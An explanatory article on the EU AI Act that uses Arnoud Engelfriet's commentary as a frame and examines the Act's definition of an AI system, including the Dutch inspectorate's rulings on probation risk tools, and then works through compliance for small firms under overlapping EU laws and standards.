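# Arnoud Engelfriet on the EU AI Act: its definition of AI and whether it can work in practice

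## Who is Arnoud Engelfriet, and what does the AI Act ask of companies?

Arnoud Engelfriet is a Dutch computer scientist and IT lawyer. He is Chief Knowledge Officer at ICTRecht, a legal consultancy in Amsterdam, and the author of *The Annotated AI Act*, a commentary on the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for those who make AI systems and those who use them at work. It raises two practical questions: which software its definition of AI covers, and whether ordinary companies can comply and regulators can check that they have.

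The Act is long enough to need a guide. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) counted 144 pages, with 113 articles, 180 recitals (the numbered explanations that come before the articles) and 13 annexes. Their paper, *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, is for software engineers and testers, while Engelfriet writes for the lawyers and compliance staff who advise them.

### Engelfriet's work

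Engelfriet has worked where IT and law meet since 1993, according to his ICTRecht profile, *Arnoud Engelfriet*. He spent ten years as intellectual-property counsel at Philips and holds the titles of Dutch and European patent attorney. WordCamp Netherlands' speaker biography, also titled *Arnoud Engelfriet*, gives his time at Philips as nine years and dates his move to ICTRecht to 2008. He now leads the firm's training arm, the ICTRecht Academy, and lectures at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. He also built NDA Lynn, an AI program that reads non-disclosure agreements, according to The Next Web's *All Articles By Arnoud Engelfriet*.

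Most Dutch readers will know Engelfriet from Ius Mentis, his website on law and technology. He has blogged every working day since 2007. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London lists the site in its research guide. The entry, *Ius Mentis*, describes it as a resource for lawyers and people working in ICT, with "crash course" sections that introduce basic definitions alongside the legal information.

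*The Annotated AI Act* is a more technical work. ICTRecht planned the first edition for July 2024, directly after the law's official publication. On its order page, the firm promised an analysis of each section with practical interpretations, worked examples and cross-references between articles. The current edition dates from 1 October 2025. The Dutch bookseller Wristers lists it at 450 pages, with commentary on every article, 168 literature references and notes throughout on issues the legislators left unsettled. Like other legal commentaries, it lets practitioners go straight to the article that is causing trouble, but it can go out of date when the law changes. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, so anyone using the 2025 edition has to check its text against the current law.

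Engelfriet also published a 2024 article with D.J.G. Visser in the journal *Auteursrecht* on whether the "opt-out" works. The opt-out lets rightholders exclude their works from text and data mining. *AI (Act) en auteursrecht* (2024) cites the article in discussing the Act's copyright provisions, which require makers of large AI models to respect these opt-outs.

ICTRecht has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI inventories and training, as described in *An AI Compliance Officer (AICO) within your organisation*, and charges €3,075 before VAT for the compliance-officer course that Engelfriet initiated.

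Engelfriet's view of the Act as a whole is unclear. The firm, ICTRecht, describes it favourably in *Discover everything about the AI Act. Download our Cheat Sheet*, as a law that "paves the way for innovation while limiting risks" to safety and fundamental rights. But that text is unsigned, and there is no signed verdict by Engelfriet to support it. His article-by-article book on the Act doesn't settle the question either. He evidently wants people to be able to use the law, but he could want that whether he admires it or thinks it badly drafted. Pointing out open issues is part of a commentator's job and doesn't imply opposition to regulating AI.

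### A product-safety law for software

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft contained prohibitions and a system of conformity assessment. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission adapted this system from EU product-safety law. The Dutch law professors Meuwese and Wolswinkel place the political breakthrough in December 2023. Rounds of votes and linguistic corrections followed, and the EU published the final text on 12 July 2024. The preamble to the Dutch version, the European Union's *Verordening (EU) 2024/1689 van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2024), cites two treaty articles in particular as the Act's basis, Article 114 on the internal market and Article 16 on the protection of personal data. The Act is therefore largely a law about putting goods on a market, even where its purpose is to protect people's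 rights.

The product-safety method, known in Brussels as the New Legislative Framework, works the same way for toys and lifts. The law sets general safety requirements. The manufacturer works out how to meet them, tests the product, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. For some products, an independent body must check the work first. Once products are on sale, national regulators can inspect them and act against unsafe ones.

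An AI system therefore usually needs no licence of the kind a medicine needs. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment or exam marking, the company that makes the system assesses it itself. This keeps the procedure comparatively light but makes it depend heavily on how the company reads the law. This approach also assumes that a product has a purpose its maker can state in advance. A lift has such a purpose, but a program that can draft a letter or rank job applicants on request has none, or none in the same sense. Some of the Act's more awkward provisions exist to deal with that difference.

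### The risk groups

Duties under the Act depend mostly on what a system is for. The usual presentation has four groups.

| Group | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring; building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet; emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may market or use a system for these practices |
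| High-risk AI systems (Article 6) | Safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts; systems for selecting job applicants, marking exams or scoring credit | Extensive duties for the maker, a shorter list for the user |
| Transparency risk (Article 50) | Chatbots; generators of text, images or sound; deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or its output |
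| Minimal risk | Spam filters; stock forecasts | No duties specific to this group |

High-risk systems create most of the work for companies. A system is high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product that already needs an independent safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The maker must document why the exemption applies, and systems that profile people cannot qualify for it. In its *Factsheet De AI act*, ICTRecht calls this an unambiguous step-by-step plan. The order of the steps is clear, but terms such as "significant risk" leave more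 room for argument than that description suggests.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems resemble good engineering practice. In its Dutch summary, the European Commission mentions logging to make results traceable, detailed documentation for the authorities, clear information for the organisation using the system, human oversight, and a high level of robustness, cybersecurity and accuracy. The Act also requires risk management and sets quality requirements for training data. The Digital Omnibus moved the starting dates for these requirements.

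The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and enforcement by the Commission began the same day, according to Monterie (2026) in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*. They don't fit neatly into the four layers, because they apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also subject to the transparency duties, so its maker has to meet both sets of requirements.

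The AI Act has no separate article for "minimal risk" systems. The category covers whatever the other risk categories leave out, including much of the everyday business software that counts as AI. Other laws still apply to these systems, most obviously the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when a system handles personal data.

General-purpose models fall outside this scheme. These models, which include the large language models behind most current chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Nobody can assign a model to a risk group before knowing how it will be used, so Article 53 gives model makers separate duties. They must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Under Article 55, makers of the most capable models, those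 with "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce serious dangers. The Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used. Very few companies train models on that scale, and most encounter these rules only indirectly, through the documentation their supplier receives.

### Providers and deployers

The Act assigns duties by role, and two roles matter to nearly every company. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. Importers and distributors also have duties. In *Rules for working with safe AI*, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency expressly counts businesses that have a system built for their own use as providers, so a company that has never employed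 a programmer can still have the provider's heavier duties.

A company's role can also change after a system is sold. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

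### A web shop's chatbot, step by step

Suppose a garden furniture shop with twelve employees subscribes to a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns. A software vendor sells the chatbot under its own brand and built it on another company's language model.

The shop first has to know which systems it uses. The Dutch interior ministry's (Ministerie van BZK) guide, *AI verordening Handreiking AI systemen*, advises organisations to first list all their algorithms and automated decision-making, and then ask which of them are AI systems. It recommends this broad inventory because the Act's definition may not fit well. The shop's list might include the chatbot, a spam filter, a stock forecast and a spreadsheet that calculates shipping costs.

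The chatbot is almost certainly an AI system. It is built on a language model and infers from the customer's question what reply to generate, and this capacity for inference is meant to separate AI from ordinary software. If the shop had instead bought a menu with fixed buttons and replies, it would probably not be an AI system. The stock forecast could be harder to classify than either, depending on how it works.

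The next step is to determine the shop's role. The ministry's *GenAI compliance FAQ* (2026) also covers roles before high-risk systems. The vendor is the provider of the chatbot, the company behind the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the shop is a deployer. The shop would be the provider if it had commissioned its own chatbot and put it on the site under its own name. It is less clear whether renaming a bought chatbot would make the shop a provider, because the Article 25 rule that turns a rebrander into a provider applies only to high-risk systems.

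The next step is to determine the risk group. Answering questions about returns is not a prohibited practice and does not appear in Annex III, but it does fall under the transparency rules. Small additions can change this. If the vendor offers a voice version that infers from a customer's tone whether they are angry, the system performs emotion recognition, which is on the Annex III list. If the shop used the same function on its own telephone staff, it would be doing something that Article 5 forbids.

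For the plain version of the chatbot, the duties are modest. NPO Radio 1's *Bedrijven moeten AI-systeem kenbaar maken* (2026) described the new rule as an obligation on companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system and not a real person. Article 50 puts this duty specifically on the provider, who must design the chatbot so that customers are informed, unless it is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider must also make sure that the generated text carries a mark that other software can detect. It is sensible for the shop to check that the notice is there, leave it switched on, and handle the names and addresses in the chat logs under the GDPR. This may take an afternoon for someone who knows what to check.

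Now suppose that the shop advertises for a warehouse manager, receives two hundred applications and has the chatbot question the candidates and rank them. Evaluating candidates is on the Annex III list. Ranking people on their personal characteristics is profiling, so the exemption for harmless systems doesn't apply. (It might still have covered a tool that only sorted incoming letters by the vacancy they mention.) The vendor sold a customer-service product, so the shop has changed its purpose by using it for recruitment. Article 25 therefore makes the shop the provider of a high-risk AI system, responsible for the risk management, the technical file and the conformity assessment of software it did not write and cannot inspect. The vendor has to cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

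The shop could have avoided most of this by buying a tool that a vendor sells for recruitment, which might look the same on the applicant's screen. The vendor would then have the provider's duties. As deployer, the shop would have to follow the instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them.

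## Is the definition of an AI system too broad or too vague?

Almost none of the AI Act applies to software that does not meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Critics say this definition is too broad, covering even statistical methods that are decades old, and too vague for companies and regulators to tell what it covers. These are separate complaints, since a definition that covered "all software" would be far too broad but perfectly clear.

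### "Excel on steroids"

No signed text by Engelfriet on Article 3(1) has been found, so it is unknown which complaint he would make, or whether his view changed between the 2021 draft, the final text and the Commission's guidelines of 2025. His closest known remark is in a LinkedIn post of 27 June 2025, which Smit quotes and answers in *De verboden metafoor*. In it, Engelfriet objected to lawyers describing computers in human terms. He wrote that AI does not learn, understand or think, called it "Excel on steroids", and said lawyers should begin with what a system does.

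The post was about copyright. Smit, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, suspects that Engelfriet was thinking of a Californian ruling that likened training a model to how children learn. He agrees that metaphors are a poor basis for legal analysis, but finds this one inaccurate for generative AI, which runs on neural networks trained on human works and produces output partly by chance.

It is also sensible to start with what a system does when applying Article 3(1). The spreadsheet comparison is less helpful, because the Commission places ordinary spreadsheets outside the definition. A lawyer who accepts that AI is a stronger Excel still has to work out how much stronger it must be to make a legal difference. Engelfriet's firm, ICTRecht, answers briefly in an unsigned factsheet, *De AI Act*, that an algorithm is AI only if it derives rules itself. Elsewhere, ICTRecht describes the Act's scope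 as "very broad", to inform clients rather than to criticise the Act.

### From a list of techniques to a single verb

The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI as software that was developed with a method listed in an annex and that produced predictions, decisions or similar outputs for objectives set by humans. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "statistical approaches", which covered a great deal of ordinary data analysis.

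The draft's definition was soon criticized as too broad. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewic (2021) argued that it would bring a broad array of software under regulation at significant cost, and that a narrower definition would make the law better targeted and cheaper. Vagueness was a smaller problem, since a developer could at least check whether a method was on the draft's list.

By September 2023, both the European Parliament and the Council wanted to follow the OECD's definition. The Dutch AI Coalition's *Overzicht veelgestelde vragen met betrekking tot de regel en wetgeving van AI* (2023) quotes the wording of the time, which described a machine-based system that can influence its environment by producing an output for a given set of objectives. The OECD was already discussing an update, and the version it adopted that November added the verb "infer", describing a system that infers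 from its input how to generate outputs. The EU took over most of that new wording.

The legislators dropped the list of techniques, which had expressly mentioned statistics, but they did not exclude statistics. In November 2024, two members of the European Parliament, Voss and Hahn, asked the Commission how it would keep simple statistical techniques out. The Commission answered that neither Article 3(1) nor recital 12 explicitly excludes statistical methods, as quoted in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026).

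### The seven elements

Lawyers usually split Article 3(1) into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little.

| Element | What the Act requires | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system runs on a machine | Scoring on paper; even biological hardware counts if it can compute |
| Autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Systems that work solely under full manual control |
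| Adaptiveness | Nothing: a system "may" change after deployment | Nothing |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit goals | Almost nothing |
| Inference | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs | Traditional software, depending on the reading |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or the like | Very little, because the list is open |
| Influence | The output can affect a physical or virtual environment | Very little, because data flows count as an environment |

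The autonomy test is less strict than it looks. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that a system under full manual control falls outside the definition, whether that control is direct or runs through automated controls. But according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is independent enough if it generates the output by itself, even when a person types in all the data. A pocket calculator can do that. The Commission adds that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", so whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on inference.

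In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada applied all seven elements of the definition to a medical example, a logistic regression for rheumatic disease, and similarly found that several of them do little to distinguish AI systems from other systems.

The inference requirement also excludes few systems if one reads only the article. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that a calculator, too, turns input into output. They cite a 2024 warning from the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, that almost all IT systems qualify if a system needs only the ability to generate outputs. The European Commission's guidelines nevertheless explain inference, in a parenthesis, as a system's "capacity to generate outputs".

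Recital 12 supplies the missing threshold, which is that inference must go beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. It names two kinds of technique that can do this: machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to reach an objective, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a system draws conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The recital excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

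That distinction works in clear cases, such as a language model, which counts as an AI system, or a payroll program, which does not. It works less well for an expert system, whose rules humans wrote but which still counts as knowledge-based AI, or for a formula whose numbers came from a statistical analysis. In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) conclude that the inference criterion remains vague and ambiguous when applied to real examples.

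### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission published its guidelines on 6 February 2025. They do not bind courts, and the Commission can change them. They exclude four groups of software from the definition.

The first is software that improves or speeds up mathematical optimisation. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) summarises the rest: basic data processing, such as spreadsheets, dashboards and databases; classical heuristics, such as a chess program that relies only on minimax search; and simple prediction from basic statistics, such as averages. AI Law Decoded's *What Is an AI System, Actually?* quotes the Commission's reason, which is that these systems have "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Limited capacity is a matter of degree, and the Commission doesn't say how to measure it.

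Whether the garden furniture shop's stock forecast is an AI system depends on how the program works. If it averages the sales of past weeks, it is almost exactly the Commission's example of simple prediction, estimating a shop's daily demand from earlier averages. If it fits a model to sales, season and weather, it is probably an AI system. The owner cannot tell which it is from the screen and would have to ask the vendor. The answer makes little practical difference, though, because the forecast is a minimal-risk use either way.

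Regression is harder to classify and far more common in sensitive decisions. A regression estimates from past data how much each factor contributes to an outcome. The guidelines' passage on optimisation concerns software that accelerates or approximates established methods, and it mentions linear and logistic regression as examples of those methods. That does not describe a bank predicting who will repay a loan, though a hurried reader could conclude that the passage puts all ordinary regression outside the Act. The bank's model is much closer to the Commission's description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known outcomes and applies the result to new cases.

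The law firm Linklaters, in *EU*, calls the definition opaque and says the guidelines make it even less clear. This criticism is fair for regression, where two competent lawyers could give the bank different advice and both cite the Commission.

### The probation service's algorithms

The Dutch justice inspectorate has since applied the definition to software used by the probation service, which advises courts on suspects and offenders. Probation staff have to use tools that estimate the chance of reoffending, and the inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined four of them in its early 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. It concluded that one of them, OxRec, is an AI system, and that the other three, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which assess male sex offenders, are not.

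OxRec is based on Cox proportional hazards regression, a method for estimating patient survival that the statistician David Cox published in 1972. OxRec's developers fitted the model to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, including whether and when each had reoffended, to calculate a weight for each characteristic. The Dutch version uses thirteen characteristics, including age, sex, income, drug addiction and a score for the person's neighbourhood.

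For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to a person's score and being a woman subtracts 1.364. In a Cox model these weights act on the logarithm of the rate at which people reoffend. Drug misuse therefore multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.5, and being a woman cuts it to about a quarter, other things being equal. The software adds up the weights and converts the total into a percentage. In its standard form the conversion is

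chance of reoffending by time *t* = 1 − *S*₀(*t*)^exp(score)

where *S*₀(*t*) is the share of people with a score of zero who have not reoffended by then.

The probation service told the inspectorate that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning. That argument fails because the Act makes adaptiveness optional. It would also exempt most machine learning, since developers usually train a model once and then leave it unchanged.

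The inspectorate then considered the remaining elements of the definition. OxRec runs on a computer, and its explicit objective is to predict reoffending. It has some autonomy, because staff enter the thirteen inputs but the software works out the result. That result is a prediction, and it influences at least a virtual environment, because it goes into the service's case software. In the inspectorate's view, OxRec also infers, because its weights were produced by supervised machine learning on labelled data.

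For this last step, the inspectorate relied on a less conspicuous passage in the guidelines, where the Commission says that an element of the definition may be present while developers build a system and absent when people use it, or the other way round. OxRec learned during development, but in daily use it only applies fixed numbers. Without the Commission's view, it would be much harder to find inference in OxRec.

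STATIC-99R has ten questions, most worth 0 or 1 point. A total of up to 1 means low risk, and anything above 5 means high risk. STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 work in a similar way with other questions. The inspectorate dealt with all three in one sentence, reasoning that the tools do not infer because humans devised the calculation rules.

The practical difference is large. OxRec comes close to falling under the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling, but it is not banned because a probation officer makes the final assessment. It is instead a high-risk system, and according to the inspectorate, the service must meet most of the requirements for such systems by 2 August 2030. The AI Act imposes none of these requirements on the other three tools.

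### Where the inspectorate's line is weak

Bijlsma and colleagues, who work in criminal law, AI and forensic psychiatry, find the reasoning on OxRec convincing at first sight but see two reasons for caution. One is that OxRec might be a simple prediction system of the kind the Commission exempts. They think this is unlikely because the model combines several risk factors and no rule of thumb, such as taking the average for a comparable group, would give the same result.

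Their more serious doubt concerns the border between statistics and machine learning. In a Cox regression, researchers decide beforehand which variables to include and how they relate to each other, and the algorithm only estimates the weights. A neural network can detect on its own that, for example, young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. Reserving "inference" for systems that do this would exclude naive Bayes, a common method for spam filters, which computer scientists class as machine learning even though it too only estimates weights within a fixed structure. Whether a method is called machine learning seems to depend partly on the discipline and partly on whether the user wants to explain something or predict it. OxRec's makers wanted to predict, which suits the Act's definition, since it lists predictions first among an AI system's outputs.

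The authors are less persuaded by the treatment of the other three tools, which also come from statistical research. The exclusion for rules made solely by humans seems to them to be meant for simpler things, such as a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. They also mention that the sex-offender tools might count as knowledge-based AI, which the inspectorate did not discuss.

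The inspectorate's own appendix supports them. It describes how the developers of STATIC-99R identified the factors most closely associated with sexual reoffending, in largely North American data, and gave each a fixed number of points. People set the points, but they chose the questions partly on the basis of the data, so it is hard to maintain that natural persons "solely" defined the rules. The inspectorate has a better argument on OxRec, because its weights came directly from an algorithm. Its conclusion on STATIC-99R may still be right, but it needs more than one sentence of justification.

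Engelfriet's advice to begin with what a system does is awkward to apply to OxRec and STATIC-99R, because they do nearly the same thing in use. Both add up numbers for a person's characteristics and report a level of risk. The legal difference is in how their makers obtained the numbers. Bijlsma and colleagues add that people can fill in some of these instruments on paper, in which case there is no machine-based system, although the defendant may get the same score.

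In 2022, the law professor Gijs van Dijck applied an earlier version of the definition and concluded that it covered both OxRec and STATIC-99, as Bijlsma and colleagues report. The inspectorate reads the final definition as narrower, and it is less certain whether it covers these tools.

### Would a narrower definition be better?

The argument for narrowing the definition is based on how common these methods are. Similar statistics help to predict which students will drop out, rank job applicants, judge creditworthiness and estimate the risk of heart disease. Bijlsma and colleagues warn that if all of that is AI, the Act could become a regulation of statistics or algorithms in general, with consequences that the legislators probably did not intend.

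However, the legal scholar Hildebrandt, in *Defining AI systems from the perspective of law*, defended the definition in the EU's proposal because it is meant to offer broad protection. Even simple tools can do harm, and one example is OxRec, the probation service's software. The inspectorate found three defects in the software, which had produced incorrect predictions since 2018. It estimated from simulations that in about 21% of cases the correct calculation would have put the person in a different risk category, usually a higher one.

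A narrow definition would also reward evasion. A company could fit a regression to its data, round the weights to whole points and present the result as a checklist written by experts. It would lose a little accuracy and perhaps all of its duties under the Act. The inspectorate's treatment of STATIC-99R already leaves some room for this. Nor do people necessarily pay less attention to the simpler score: probation staff's final judgement matched the sex-offender tools in 82.1% of cases, against 78% for OxRec. (The figures do not reveal what staff would have decided without the software.)

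These are good answers to the complaint about breadth, but they don't address vagueness. A definition can offer broad protection only if the people it binds can tell that it applies to them.

Another reply is that the definition's breadth matters less than it seems, because most of the Act's duties apply only to a few groups of systems. Linklaters asks whether the poor definition matters in practice. For much everyday software it hardly does, so the fear that the Act will stifle ordinary statistics is exaggerated for most uses of statistics.

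The concern about vagueness is justified in credit, recruitment and criminal justice. Uses in these fields are already on the high-risk list, so whether a simple scoring model faces the full set of requirements or none depends mainly on the definition. Organisations in these fields have also long relied on regressions and points systems. Vagueness therefore causes the most trouble where the duties are heaviest, and the limited reach of those duties does not solve that problem.

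Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation. Bijlsma and colleagues consider a narrower reading of inference defensible but do not choose between it and the broader reading. They expect that regulators in the 27 member states may diverge until the Court rules. A company that uses a regression to rank applicants or score borrowers would be safer treating it as an AI system, since the Commission's description of supervised learning and the inspectorate's decision on OxRec both support that reading. A company with a hand-made points system has much less guidance.

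## Can a small firm work out how to comply?

A small firm can usually find out which duties it has under the AI Act, but it will find it much harder to know how much work will satisfy them, because the technical standards that should specify this are unfinished. The uncertainty causes the most trouble where a product also falls under other EU laws.

Engelfriet is not known to have written under his own name about overlapping laws, the burden on small firms, the reliance on standards or what a small firm should do. His firm, ICTRecht, has covered all of these in unsigned texts.

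*SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, a survey by the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), found that half of entrepreneurs did not know about the Act, 7% were well informed and only 2–3% were actively preparing. Among firms with ten or more employees, 44% expected the law to affect them, compared with 22% of smaller firms. Ignorance of the Act may do little harm to a web shop with a chatbot, but it could be expensive for a company that makes a high-risk system.

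### One product, three laws

Suppose a company with fifteen employees sells software that helps doctors recognise skin cancer. Its developers trained a model on labelled photographs, so the product is almost certainly an AI system. A hospital uploads a picture of a mole, the software estimates the chance of melanoma, and a doctor decides what to do.

The company should start with the Medical Device Regulation, the EU law that covers products from plasters to pacemakers. Software that supplies information for a diagnosis falls into class IIa or higher. From that class upwards, a notified body (an independent testing organisation) has to assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. Because the software needs this outside check, it is also high-risk under the AI Act, which makes the company both the "manufacturer" of a medical device and the "provider" of a high-risk AI system.

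The company's role under the GDPR depends on which data it is handling. When it collects photographs to train the model, it is the "controller", because it decides why and how to use them, and it carries the main responsibility. When a hospital sends in a patient's picture for analysis, the hospital is normally the controller and the company is a "processor" that follows the hospital's instructions.

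| Subject | GDPR | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Impact assessment by the controller if people face a high risk | Risk management for patient safety | Risk management for health, safety and fundamental rights | Largely repeats |
| Paperwork | Record of data processing | Technical file | Technical file with details of data, design and testing | The two technical files repeat |
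| Quality system | None as such | Required | Required | Repeats |
| Proof of performance | None as such | Clinical evaluation | Tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Differs |
| Data | No more than necessary, with extra protection for health data | Enough clinical data to support the claims | Representative data, examined for bias | Can conflict |
| Retention | No longer than necessary | Documents for at least ten years | Documents for ten years, logs for at least six months | Can conflict |
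| Reporting | Data breaches, usually within 72 hours | Serious incidents with the device | For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental-rights law | Differs |

According to ICTRecht, the AI Act concerns the safety and reliability of the system, while the GDPR concerns whether the underlying data processing is lawful. That is a useful first division, but both laws apply to the company's training photographs. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in Bird & Bird's *AI Act in progress* that the Act overlaps with the GDPR and other digital laws, and that the relationships between them are unclear.

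The hardest case is testing for bias. If the software misses more melanomas on dark skin, the company is expected to discover and correct this under the AI Act. To do that, it may need to link health data to data on ethnic origin, and the GDPR in principle forbids using either without a specific exception. Article 4a of the amended AI Act provides one, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The company may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

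Article 4a covers bias testing only. The company still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR for training the model on patients' photographs.

A company can meet both the duty to delete and the duty to keep technical documentation for ten years, though the two seem to clash. It can keep the test method and the aggregate results and delete the patients' records. The rule on logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. The company can therefore obey all of these rules, but without a lawyer it could easily get this wrong.

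### What the company can combine

The AI Act, as amended in 2026, lets the company deal with most of the repetition in a single procedure. Article 8(2) allows the company to fit the Act's testing and documentation into what it already does under product law. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) allow the same for risk management and the quality system. Article 11(2) requires a single technical file for both laws, and Article 47(3) requires a single declaration of conformity. The notified body examines the AI requirements as part of the medical-device assessment.

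The company's risk file will already list the risk that the software misses a melanoma. The company would add the risks that this happens more often in some groups of patients, that someone manipulates the images, or that doctors come to trust the score too readily. These additions take real work, but they don't require a second file.

Finding someone to do the assessment is a practical difficulty. Existing notified bodies for medical devices have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and the company cannot assume that its own notified body will apply. Under the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these bodies can assess AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the high-risk duties for medical devices begin.

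The legislators seem inconsistent about how serious the overlap is. Recital 37 of the Omnibus says that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. However, Recital 5 aims to minimise "duplications", and the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements qualify, and until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the procedures.

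The Omnibus gave makers of machinery a more definite answer. It moved their products to a separate list, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to them directly, and the Commission will write equivalent requirements into machinery law. It did not move medical devices. The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", so some AI parts of larger products will no longer count as high-risk. That change does not help the skin-cancer company, because its software is itself the medical device.

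Another shortcut in the Act applies to the fundamental-rights impact assessment, in which certain users of high-risk systems examine whom a system could harm and how. Much of this resembles the data-protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which the new assessment "shall complement" under the original Article 27. The amended version lets users refer to the relevant parts of the data-protection assessment or copy them in, and requires the Commission's AI Office to supply a template that allows for this.

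The skin-cancer company gains nothing from this, since the duty falls on users. The hospital doesn't normally have the duty either, because Article 27 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnosis. If the company sold a version that decides who sees a doctor first, a public hospital using it would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The hospital could draw on an assessment the company had already made, so customers may ask a small supplier for one.

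### How much lighter are the rules for small firms?

Under EU law, an SME has fewer than 250 employees and stays below certain financial limits. Most companies in the Union are SMEs. The AI Act does not exempt them from the high-risk requirements, but it makes some of those requirements easier to document.

Under Article 11, an SME may provide simplified technical documentation, using a form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The original Act already gave SMEs this right, and the Omnibus extended it to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME category. The benefit to the skin-cancer company is limited, because the form simplifies only the AI Act's part of the technical file and leaves the medical-device part unchanged.

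The change to the quality system is more useful. Originally, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could use a simplified version. The Omnibus opened it to all SMEs, so a company with fifteen employees now qualifies. Under Article 17, a provider must still keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that the Act requires, so a small firm may write shorter procedures but must test just as carefully.

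The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy, which applies to almost every company that uses AI at work. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the recitals, the stricter duty burdened smaller enterprises in particular.

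ICTRecht doubts in *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) that the concessions for SMEs, which also include lower fines, will have much effect, because the heaviest obligations remain. This looks right for a maker of medical software. The cost of gathering representative photographs or testing for bias depends on the product, and a company with fifteen employees has fewer sales to spread it over.

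### How a standard becomes a legal shortcut

The high-risk requirements are deliberately general. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. According to ICTRecht's *AI standards crucial for AI Act compliance* (2026), the law sets out the "what" and harmonised standards define the "how". A standard gets its legal effect in five steps.

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard on certain requirements. For high-risk AI it did so in May 2023, addressing CEN and CENELEC.
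2. A committee of experts writes a draft. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21, which adapts many existing international standards to EU law.
3. The standards bodies publish the draft, which bears the letters "prEN", for comment. After revising it, they formally adopt it.
4. The Commission assesses the adopted standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then is it a harmonised standard.
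5. A company that follows the cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. Regulators assume that it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption matters most to a company that cannot afford a long dispute with a regulator. If the skin-cancer company follows a cited standard on data quality, an authority that finds its data inadequate has to explain why. Without a standard, the company has to justify its own method. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and a regulator can still show that the company applied the standard wrongly or that the system does not comply with the law anyway.

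Standards are formally voluntary, so the company may choose another method, but Article 17 then requires it to document how that method meets the law. A large manufacturer can pay specialists to do this. A small one may only be able to afford to follow the standard, which gives whoever writes the standard considerable influence.

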